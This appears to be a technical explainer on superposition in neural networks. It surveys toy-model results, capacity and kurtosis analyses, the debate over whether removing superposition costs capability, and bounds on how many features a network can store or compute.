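# Superposition in neural networks: removable by-product of training or necessary source of capability?

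## What superposition is and what the disagreement is about

Superposition occurs when an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Because the properties share dimensions, reading one of them picks up some error from the others. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, and it became prominent there as an explanation for why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers disagree about whether a network could do without superposition, and about what it would lose.

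### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. Each position in a layer's output list is a neuron, its value for a given input is its activation, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. A layer with 1,000 neurons turns every input into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the activation space.

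A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that a text is in French, say, or that an image contains a floppy ear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the account of features that most later work starts from. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and its strength on a given input says how far to go in that direction. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $w_i$, the activations are the sum

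$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n.$$

The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from strengths to activations, is a plain sum.

We read feature $i$ back by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, which measures how far $h$ points in that direction. If every other feature's direction is at right angles to $w_i$, the other features don't affect the reading. But a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other. With 1,001 features, some directions must overlap, so the reading for one feature can include some error, called interference, from any active features that overlap with it.

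Interference is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with a modest public presence, who presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments these models process). Two features that rare will almost never interfere with each other.

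### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features. If the features' directions are arrows of length 1 on a clock face, pointing at 12, 4 and 8, any two of them have a dot product of −1/2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through what happens when only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The readings along the three arrows are then 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU turns the two negative readings into zeros, so all three feature values are recovered exactly from two dimensions.

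With two features active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half their proper strength. With all three equally active, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish those two cases.

How much this matters depends on how often features appear together. Suppose each of the three features appears independently on one input in a hundred. Then about 3 inputs in 100 contain exactly one feature, and only about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more. The network gains a third feature, and features collide on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any. If each feature instead appeared on half of all inputs, features would collide on half of all inputs, and dropping the third feature might well be better.

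Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three arrows for red, green and blue. In their picture, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane. Limiting each colour to a mix of at most two primaries removes the ambiguity, but it also rules out salmon and white. Sparsity works like that limit, by narrowing down what the activations could mean.

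A plane also has unusually little room for features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more than 1.5 features per dimension while keeping the overlap between any two features small.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions. The directions of the features must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to within a set tolerance. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would count, even one from which no feature could be recovered. The dispute is about superposition in which the features that meet both conditions also outnumber the dimensions.

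### A mixed neuron does not prove compression

A neuron that responds to one feature only is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts some that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron fired for lipstick and wild boars, another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. For language models, Lawrence Chan's 2024 post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. (Some of the failures may be neurons with no describable pattern at all, so the figure does not count polysemantic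 neurons.)

Superposition would explain this, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But neurons can also represent several features without superposition, and the clearest demonstration is a rotation.

Suppose two features with strengths $a$ and $b$ each have their own neuron, so both neurons are monosemantic. If both feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second's becomes $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two features have two dimensions and their directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere. Adding the two activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly $a$, even when both features are active. The same construction works for 1,000 features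 in 1,000 dimensions.

In some parts of a real network, nothing keeps features from being rotated like this. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at a model's input, have no activation function acting on each coordinate, so one can rotate them, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get a model that gives identical outputs. In a layer with an activation function, the axes matter because the function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and it somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

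Chan gives a neat case where they don't line up even so. A small ReLU network that has to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

with neurons that build rough versions of the two squares. Four neurons are enough for a decent approximation, and each of them responds to both $x$ and $y$. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. Arguably $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the natural features here, and the tester went looking for the wrong ones.

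*MonoQPM* (2026) starts from a type of classifier whose structure rules out superposition among its final features, but which still learns features that look polysemantic. A list of inputs that activate a neuron is also not very strong evidence of anything. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and others, who found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

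*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists three possible explanations for a mixed neuron: feature directions that do not line up with the neurons, redundancy that training noise encourages, and superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Chan guesses that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the mixing, and he concedes that he has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, late 2026) still placed superposition among the field's "core hypotheses".

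### Why anyone would want to remove it

If every feature had its own neuron, one could list a model's features by listing its neurons. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list for safety reasons. Behavioural tests can show that a model did not deceive anyone in the cases tested, but they provide little evidence about the cases nobody thought of. A complete list of features would allow claims about the whole model. The useful claim would probably be something like "the features for deception play no part in these particular computations", since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too and so will have such features.

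Under superposition, the two lists no longer correspond. Superposition also undermines the fallback of finding one feature direction, subtracting it, and searching for the next in what remains, because subtracting a direction damages every feature that overlaps with it.

That leaves two main routes. One is to train an ordinary model and decode it afterwards, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a wide auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the activations as sums of a few learned directions. These directions don't reliably match the model's own features. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one feature into several, and that the directions can vary from one fit to the next. The other route is to build a model without superposition, and its appeal depends almost entirely on how much the model loses as a result.

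### Four positions

The literature contains roughly four views of that price.

- Superposition is necessary for capability. There are far more useful features than any affordable layer has neurons, so a network that gives up overlap must give up features, and Elhage and colleagues accordingly suggested that "superposition effectively makes models much bigger".
- Much of the mixing is incidental. Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron by chance and that training then strengthens the overlap, even with neurons to spare, which suggests that some of the mixing might go at little cost.
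- Superposition is an effect of dense architectures. A dense network runs every neuron on every input, so a neuron reserved for one rare feature is mostly wasted work, and a design that runs or connects only a few neurons at a time would lose much of the reason for sharing.
- The superposition-free equivalent is not well defined. "The same model without superposition" presupposes a definite list of the model's features, and without an agreed definition of a feature there is no fixed number of neurons that such a model would need.

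These views overlap. Lecomte and colleagues present their account as compatible with the standard one, so a given network could contain both kinds of mixing. Nearly every side can cite Elhage and colleagues, who made the capability argument, sketched the architectural one, and offered three working definitions of a feature without settling on any. The definition they leaned towards relies on the neurons of a sufficiently large model, which comes close to assuming that the larger model exists.

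Recent evidence has not settled the disagreement either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the capability view and suggests that polysemanticity may be an efficient code for a layer with too few dimensions. But *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that single neurons identify concepts better in mixture-of-experts language models than in dense ones. Mixture-of-experts models split a layer into blocks and run only a few of them on each input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which less monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and capacity rose together, and calls the question unsettled.

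### Costly in what?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "cost". A model can spend at least five different things:

- width, the number of neurons in a layer;
- total parameters, the number of places where a weight could be;
- nonzero parameters, the weights that are not fixed at zero;
- arithmetic per input, mostly multiplications;
- memory traffic, the weights that the hardware has to fetch in order to do that arithmetic.

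In an ordinary dense network all five rise together, so they are easy to treat as one, but they no longer rise together once the design changes. The example here is a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and it assumes that giving each feature its own neuron requires ten times the width, a factor chosen purely for illustration. The table counts only the weights going into the neurons and leaves out overheads such as choosing which block to run.

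| Layer | Width | Total parameters | Nonzero parameters | Multiplications per input | Weights fetched for one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Ten times wider, dense | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Ten times wider, nine in ten weights fixed at zero | 10,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million if the hardware skips zeros, otherwise 10 million | 1 million if stored compactly, otherwise 10 million |
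| Ten times wider, ten blocks, one run per input | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |

Each of the three wider layers has ten times as many neurons as the original. The last one uses the same number of multiplications as the original, and so does the one with mostly zero weights on suitable hardware. Whether either could match the original's capability is an empirical question. The table doesn't show that a batch of varied inputs will soon use all ten blocks, so the hardware has to fetch all 10 million weights anyway.

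Which column matters depends on which resource is scarce. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) treat the number of neurons as a budget separate from the number of nonzero parameters. They argue that moving those parameters through memory is often a bigger bottleneck on modern accelerators than arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues, who emphasize arithmetic, expected a superposition model with $n$ neurons to perform about as well as a monosemantic one with $kn$ neurons, for some $k$ well above 1. They therefore expected removing superposition to hurt performance badly at a fixed number of neurons, but thought it much less clear that superposition was the best arrangement at a fixed amount of arithmetic. The claim that removing superposition hurts performance can be true for one budget and false for another in the same model, so it is meaningful only if it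 specifies the budget.

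## The case that superposition makes a model effectively larger

To argue that superposition adds capability, Elhage and colleagues imagine a very wide layer in which every feature has its own neuron. Since features are rare, nearly all of those neurons are at zero on any given input. A real layer with $n$ neurons could therefore hold a compressed copy of the wide layer's activations. On this view, ordinary networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Rarer features collide less often, so the real layer can match a larger number $kn$ of dedicated neurons.

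### The toy autoencoder

To find out whether training would actually produce such a code, Elhage and colleagues built a very small model and fed it artificial data. Each input is a list of feature strengths, which stand in for the activations of the imaginary wide layer. Each strength is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the list $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the original with the transpose of the same matrix:

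$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a list of constants, one per feature, called biases. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance weight $I_i$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\right].$$

In one run the model had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the model stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic results.

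The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the loss for a closely related linear model comes down to two sums,

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In the linear model, an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than its overlap raises the second. A ReLU removes negative readings, as in the clock-face example, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors. So when only one feature is active, much of the interference causes no error. The rarer the features are, the larger the share of non-empty inputs that have only one active feature.

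### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a model with one dimension and no biases. Each feature is independently active with probability $p$ and uniform on $[0,1]$ when active. The model can store $h = x_1$ and drop the second feature, or store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

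Dropping $x_2$ costs $x_2^2$ whenever that feature is active. The average of $x^2$ over $[0,1]$ is $1/3$, so the expected error is $p/3$.

For the shared dimension, the error depends on how many features are active:

- If neither is active, $h = 0$ and both readings are correct.
- If only $x_1$ is active, $h = x_1$ and the readings are $x_1$ and 0. If only $x_2$ is active, $h = -x_2$ and the readings are 0 and $x_2$. Both are again correct.
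- If both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, the readings are the difference between the two strengths for the larger feature and 0 for the smaller one. Each reading is too low by exactly the smaller strength, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller strength.

The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has density $2(1-t)$, so its average square is

$$\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 2\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac16.$$

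Twice that is $1/3$, and multiplying by the probability of a collision gives $p^2/3$.

| Expected squared error | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature stored, the other dropped ($p/3$) | 0.167 | 0.00333 |
| Both features in one dimension ($p^2/3$) | 0.0833 | 0.0000333 |

Sharing halves the error for features active half the time and divides it by 100 for features active 1% of the time.

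We can calculate $k$ from the same numbers. If every dimension of an $n$-dimensional layer holds such a pair, the layer stores $2n$ features with a total error of $np^2/3$. A layer with $kn$ dimensions, each dedicated to one feature, would have to drop $(2-k)n$ of those features, for a total error of $(2-k)np/3$. The two errors are equal when $k = 2 - p$, which is 1.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.99 at $p = 0.01$. With pairs, $k$ can't exceed 2 however rare the features are, so a larger $k$ requires storing more than two features per dimension.

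Leaving out the biases makes sharing look slightly better than it is. With a bias, a model that drops $x_2$ could always output that feature's average, $p/2$, which reduces the error to $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.104, still higher than the error from sharing a dimension, but $k$ falls from 1.5 to 1.2. When $p$ exceeds $4/7$, dropping a feature produces less error than this way of sharing. At $p = 0.01$ the correction hardly matters.

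A third arrangement puts both features in the same direction, so the model stores only their sum and the two values can't be recovered separately. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model without biases exactly and found that this arrangement is best when the features are common and both are important, with weights of about $1/\sqrt{2}$ each. For two equally important features, its error is also $p/3 - p^2/4$, so it too has a lower error than the opposite pair when $p$ is above $4/7$.

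Shi and colleagues use two features in one dimension to show how much recovery depends on the decoder. As the features become rarer, the share of each feature's variance that a ReLU recovers approaches 100%, while the best linear readout never gets above 50%. In the example above, the ReLU recovers 60% at $p = 0.5$ and 99.5% at $p = 0.01$.

### The phase diagram

Real features differ in importance, so Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were active. They trained ten models at each setting and compared the results with exact losses for the candidate arrangements. The resulting map has three regions. In one the model drops the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and in the third the two features share it. The boundaries between the regions are abrupt,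 so Elhage and colleagues call them phase changes.

The hand calculation gives a rough version of this map. In the shared arrangement each feature has an expected error of $p^2/6$. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$, dropping the second costs $Ip/3$, and dropping the first costs $p/3$. Sharing is therefore best when

$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I} \quad\text{and}\quad p < \frac{2}{1+I}.$$

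For $I = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.18. The model should store both features if they are active less often than that, and only the first if they are active more often. For $I = 10$ the limit is the same, but above it the model should store only the second feature. So a sufficiently rare feature is worth storing even in a dimension that already holds one ten times as important.

### Capacity and the kurtosis threshold

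With many features and many dimensions, comparing arrangements one at a time is hopeless. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

which is roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The three arrows on a clock face have $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$ each, which adds up to 2, the dimension of the plane. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

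If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, moving capacity to the first feature lowers the total loss. At the optimum, all the features that have a fraction of a dimension would therefore gain equally from a little more. If each addition of capacity to a feature reduces the loss less than the last, the best division spreads capacity out, so features share dimensions. If each addition reduces the loss more than the last, the best division gives every feature either a full dimension or none.

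To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, using too few quadratic neurons. The answer depends on the kurtosis of the features, which for a feature with mean zero is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2}.$$

Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. When features have variance 1, the expected loss is

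$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i(\lVert w_i\rVert^2-v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum measures how badly the model weights the real features, and the second measures interference. Kurtosis multiplies only the first sum and rises as features become rarer, so interference then matters relatively less. When kurtosis is 3 or lower, an optimal model never needs to share a dimension between features. Above 3, giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns, and every feature whose importance lies between $2t/(\kappa-1)$ and $t$ gets a fraction of a dimension, where $t$ depends on the total capacity available. The model drops features below that range and gives each feature above it a full dimension.

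A feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniform over a range symmetric around zero when active, has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. Consider the case of six features in three dimensions, where five have importance 1. At $p = 0.5$, the kurtosis is 3.6, and the sixth feature shares dimensions with the others only if its importance falls in the band between 0.85 and 1.16. At $p = 0.01$, the kurtosis is 180 and the band widens to between 0.018 and 2.46, which makes superposition the normal case.

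The number 3 is specific to the quadratic model and shouldn't be applied to language models. When Scherlis and colleagues tried other activation functions, the map kept its general shape, but the size of the shared region changed. In the autoencoder with six features in three dimensions, a feature could stay in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The budget rule is more general because it requires only that extra capacity never hurts and that every permitted division of capacity has a set of directions that achieves it.

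### How large the multiple could be

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the autoencoder at a much larger scale and gave a short proof that a layer without superposition is not optimal when features are independent and rare. The proof starts with a layer in which every dimension holds one feature, then adds a feature pointing opposite to an existing one. This reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $p$, the probability that a feature is active, because the model now recovers a feature it used to miss. Interference between the two features increases the loss by an amount proportional to $p^2$, because it occurs only when both are active. When $p$ is small, the reduction is larger than the increase.

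Their main experiments used 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. At every width they tried, the trained model represented more features than it had dimensions. Narrow models still split the features into a stored group and a dropped group, even though no feature mattered more than any other. Above a critical width the model stored all of them. If $N$ is the number of features and $E$ the average number active, that width grows in proportion to

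$$E\,\ln\frac{N}{E}.$$

If the constant in front is 1, the critical width for these features is about 265, or 38 features per dimension. If the features were ten times rarer, with only 5 active on average, the critical width would be about 38, or 263 features per dimension. The rarer features can be packed about seven times as densely, and in this sense rarity makes the simulated network larger.

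However, $k$ is somewhat lower than the number of features per dimension, because reading a feature from a shared direction brings interference that a dedicated neuron avoids. Guo and colleagues derive approximate loss formulas that can be used to estimate $k$. A layer 1,000 wide that stores all 10,000 features has ten features per dimension. With 50 active features, its error matches that of a dedicated layer about 8.7 times as wide, and with 10 active features, about 9.7 times as wide. The reduction in $k$ is modest once the layer is well above the critical width.

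All of this concerns storage. A layer that has to compute new features from the old ones faces tighter limits.

### Computing with shared neurons

If superposition could only store features, a network would have to unpack them before doing anything with them, and the comparison with a larger network would be weak. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave a small network a nonlinear task, taking the absolute value of every feature. Strengths now ranged from −1 to 1. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, since

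$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and a network with three features and six neurons learned just that.

They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When each feature was active on 100% or 30% of inputs, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a handful were highly polysemantic and mostly represented unimportant features, while the neurons for the most important features tended to remain dedicated to one feature. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network cannot compute an absolute value without its hidden ReLUs, so the mixed neurons must have been doing useful computation.

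Part of the mechanism can be interpreted. In some cases one neuron takes in two features at very different strengths, say $2a - \tfrac12 b$, and its output goes to the two answers with the reverse weights, $\tfrac12$ and 2. Each feature gets the right answer when it drives the neuron alone. But $a$ also produces a large false answer for $b$, while $b$ barely disturbs the answer for $a$. A second neuron pushes the answer for $b$ far down whenever $a$ would cause that false answer. The result is negative, so the final ReLU removes it. The network therefore uses an extra neuron to turn a large error into a small one.

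This was the first sign that a network can compute in superposition as well as store features that way. It says little about how much a network gains. Elhage and colleagues point out that the losses can't be compared across the series, because changing how often features are active changes the task itself. (A comparison at a fixed activity rate avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition that way, against the best non-overlapping code of the same width.)

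The importance weights also limit what the experiment could show. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it, so the top 20 features carried 98.8% of the total importance. A network that gave two neurons to each of those 20 and ignored the other 80 would have missed very little. If importance had instead fallen as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the other 80 features would have carried 31% of it. Whether a model with $k$ times as many features is much more capable depends on how quickly the usefulness of features falls off. Elhage and colleagues list this rate among the things nobody has measured for real models.

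### The price of removing it

Superposition is easy to remove from the toy models. Elhage and colleagues did it by adding an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. A feature of strength 1 adds 1 to that sum if it lies along one neuron, but $\sqrt2$ if it is spread equally over two. The penalty therefore favours directions that line up with neurons, and it eliminates features that aren't important enough to justify their activations. This removes the superposition but leaves the model with a higher loss.

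"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports the effect of training on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. Superposition makes a toy model more than three times as vulnerable to these examples because an attacker can exploit every overlap between features. Training on them reduced superposition, but eliminating it took changes as large as 80% of the input's size.

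Elhage and colleagues expected a large drop in performance in real models, which they extrapolated from these results and from the rarity of features in language. The toy results show that the loss goes up, but how much it would rise in a language model would depend on how many features the model has, how rare they are and how much they matter, all of which were unknown.

However, they expected mild regularization to remove a little superposition with almost no increase in loss. If training has found the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, a small change in that amount should barely affect it, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, went further with a different toy set-up. They made models more monosemantic without any increase in loss by steering training towards a different local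 minimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves. The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases. So the higher loss under an L1 penalty is partly due to the penalty itself, and other ways of making neurons more monosemantic may not raise the loss as much.

### How far the argument carries

The toy results hold the number of neurons fixed, so the argument for a large $k$ is about width. It also relies on knowing the features. Experimenters choose the features in the toy models, so they know exactly how many there are and how often each is active. No one has such a list for a trained language model, so the formulas lack the inputs they need. Elhage and colleagues instead support the argument with patterns that fit it. For example, later layers of the image model InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons, as one would expect if high-level features like floppy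 ears are rarer than edges. This is suggestive, but a correlation with depth could have other causes.

This argument assumes that features occur independently. The error $p^2/3$ comes from two features colliding by chance. If they always appeared together, the chance of a collision would be $p$, the shared dimension would have an error of $p/3$, and sharing would have no advantage over dropping one of them, however rare they were. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result about identifying which features are active. If features switch on independently, a suitable layer of width $d$ can almost always handle on the order of $d/\ln N$ active features. If any combination might occur, the guarantee holds only up to the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

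Training can adapt to correlations, though. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to put correlated features at right angles and features that never occur together in opposite directions. When there was room for only one of two correlated features, the model sometimes stored their sum and discarded the difference. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features correlated in a circle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the model arranged the features in a circle, so that an active feature helped to reconstruct its neighbours. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. In text, an active "December" feature can likewise help to reconstruct "Christmas".

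Correlation between features can make interference less harmful than it would be if the features were independent, but correlated features also carry overlapping information. A layer that stores 10,000 of them is therefore arguably simulating a smaller network than one with 10,000 unrelated neurons.

The last assumption is about the loss. Toy autoencoders are trained to reproduce their inputs under squared error, while a language model is trained to predict the next token under cross-entropy, the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic paper with several of the same authors, reports that this difference changed the team's view of the whole project. They too had expected that models without superposition would be possible but would perform much worse. They then trained models with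 very sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The mixed neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. Under squared error on the predicted probabilities, both options give a loss of 1/2, so training a toy model that way doesn't favor the mixed neuron.

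Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models. Some of what a language model gains from polysemantic neurons may come from grouping features coarsely, which requires neither overlapping directions nor a simulated larger network. If so, a drop in performance after forcing every neuron to respond to one feature would overstate how much superposition itself contributes to capability.

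## How many features a network of given width can compute

Computing new features takes much more width than storing them, which limits how much superposition can increase a network's effective size. Below, $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer, $m$ is the number of features, and $s$ is the number of features active at once.

### How little width storage needs

If $s$ is fixed, a layer needs a width of only about $\log m$ to store $m$ features. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about nearly perpendicular directions. Doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features the layer can store.

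The width depends much more heavily on $s$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a single dot product can read each feature back. People often treat the two as one. The second claim matters for computation because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If reading a feature takes a more complicated procedure, the neuron can't use that feature in one step.

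Garg and colleagues prove that if one linear readout has to work for every combination of $s$ active features, a width of order $s^2\log m$ is enough, and a width of order

$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{m}{s}$$

is necessary. The width is thus nearly quadratic in the number of active features. A decoder that solves an optimization problem for each input needs only about $s\log(m/s)$, which is linear in $s$.

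The square comes from the worst case. Random directions in $n$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt n$. If 50 features are active and their overlaps with the feature being read all have the same sign, the total interference is $50/\sqrt n$, and keeping it below 0.1 takes 250,000 neurons. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels, leaving about $\sqrt{50/n}$, and 5,000 neurons are enough. Both figures ignore logarithmic factors. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out in reply to Garg and colleagues that a width linear in the number of active features, $s$, is sufficient if the readout only has to work with high probability.

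Garg and colleagues also had to rule out arrangements in which the readout directions differ from the feature directions. Their proof uses a matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is how strongly the readout for feature $i$ responds to feature $j$. After rescaling, this matrix has rank at most $n$ and ones on its diagonal. Noga Alon proved that such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is low. The same holds for every large subset of the features, so there must be many interfering pairs, and some readout must respond noticeably to at least $2s$ other features. At least $s$ of those responses have the same sign, and activating those $s$ features together makes the readout inaccurate. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't help much.

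Even with this restriction, the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its width, as long as few are active at once. If storage were the only limit, superposition could let a network act like an almost arbitrarily larger one.

### Why computing costs parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how large a network must be to compute $m'$ new features from $m$ old ones, where each feature is Boolean (either on or off). They study two families of tasks. In one, each new feature is the AND of two old ones, on only when both are on, and a task is a list of $m'$ pairs. In the other, the new features are the old ones in a different order, so a task is a permutation. A single architecture must be able to perform every task in a family, with only its weights changing between tasks.

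A counting argument gives the lower bound. Weights that take up $B$ bits have $2^B$ possible settings, so the architecture can compute at most $2^B$ different functions. There are $m!$ permutations of $m$ features, so an architecture that can compute any of them needs at least $\log_2 m!$ bits, which is of order $m\log m$. For a million features that is about 18.5 million bits. The same argument applies to ANDs. Even if the set of pairs is fixed, the $m'$ outputs can be arranged in $m'!$ ways, so the weights need on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits.

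This argument holds for any activation function and any wiring, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. It also holds, with a lower bound, if the network may give wrong answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Adler and Shavit pick out a set of permutations that differ from each other on more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of inputs, so that even a network with these errors is closer to the right permutation than to any other in the set. The set contains at least $((1-2\varepsilon)m)!$ permutations. With 1,000 features and a tenth of the answers wrong, the requirement falls only from about 8,500 bits to about 6,600.

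When a network computes ANDs for a list of input pairs, its measured accuracy depends on the test inputs. Most pairs of active inputs may not be on the list, and a network that always outputs zeros would then be right nearly all the time. Adler and Shavit avoid this by testing only inputs that activate one of the listed pairs.

To get from bits to neurons, they assume a fixed number of layers, each with an $n\times n$ weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The network then has on the order of $n^2$ bits, so

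$$n \ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{m'\log m'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m' \ \le\ C\,\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. The second inequality is the ceiling on computed features, and Adler and Shavit describe it as the first limit of this kind below exponential.

In a network 1,000 neurons wide, a single weight matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 16 million bits, enough to specify a permutation of at most about 875,000 features. With 10,000 neurons, the limit is about 65 million. Making the network ten times wider therefore raises the limit about 75-fold, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially with width.

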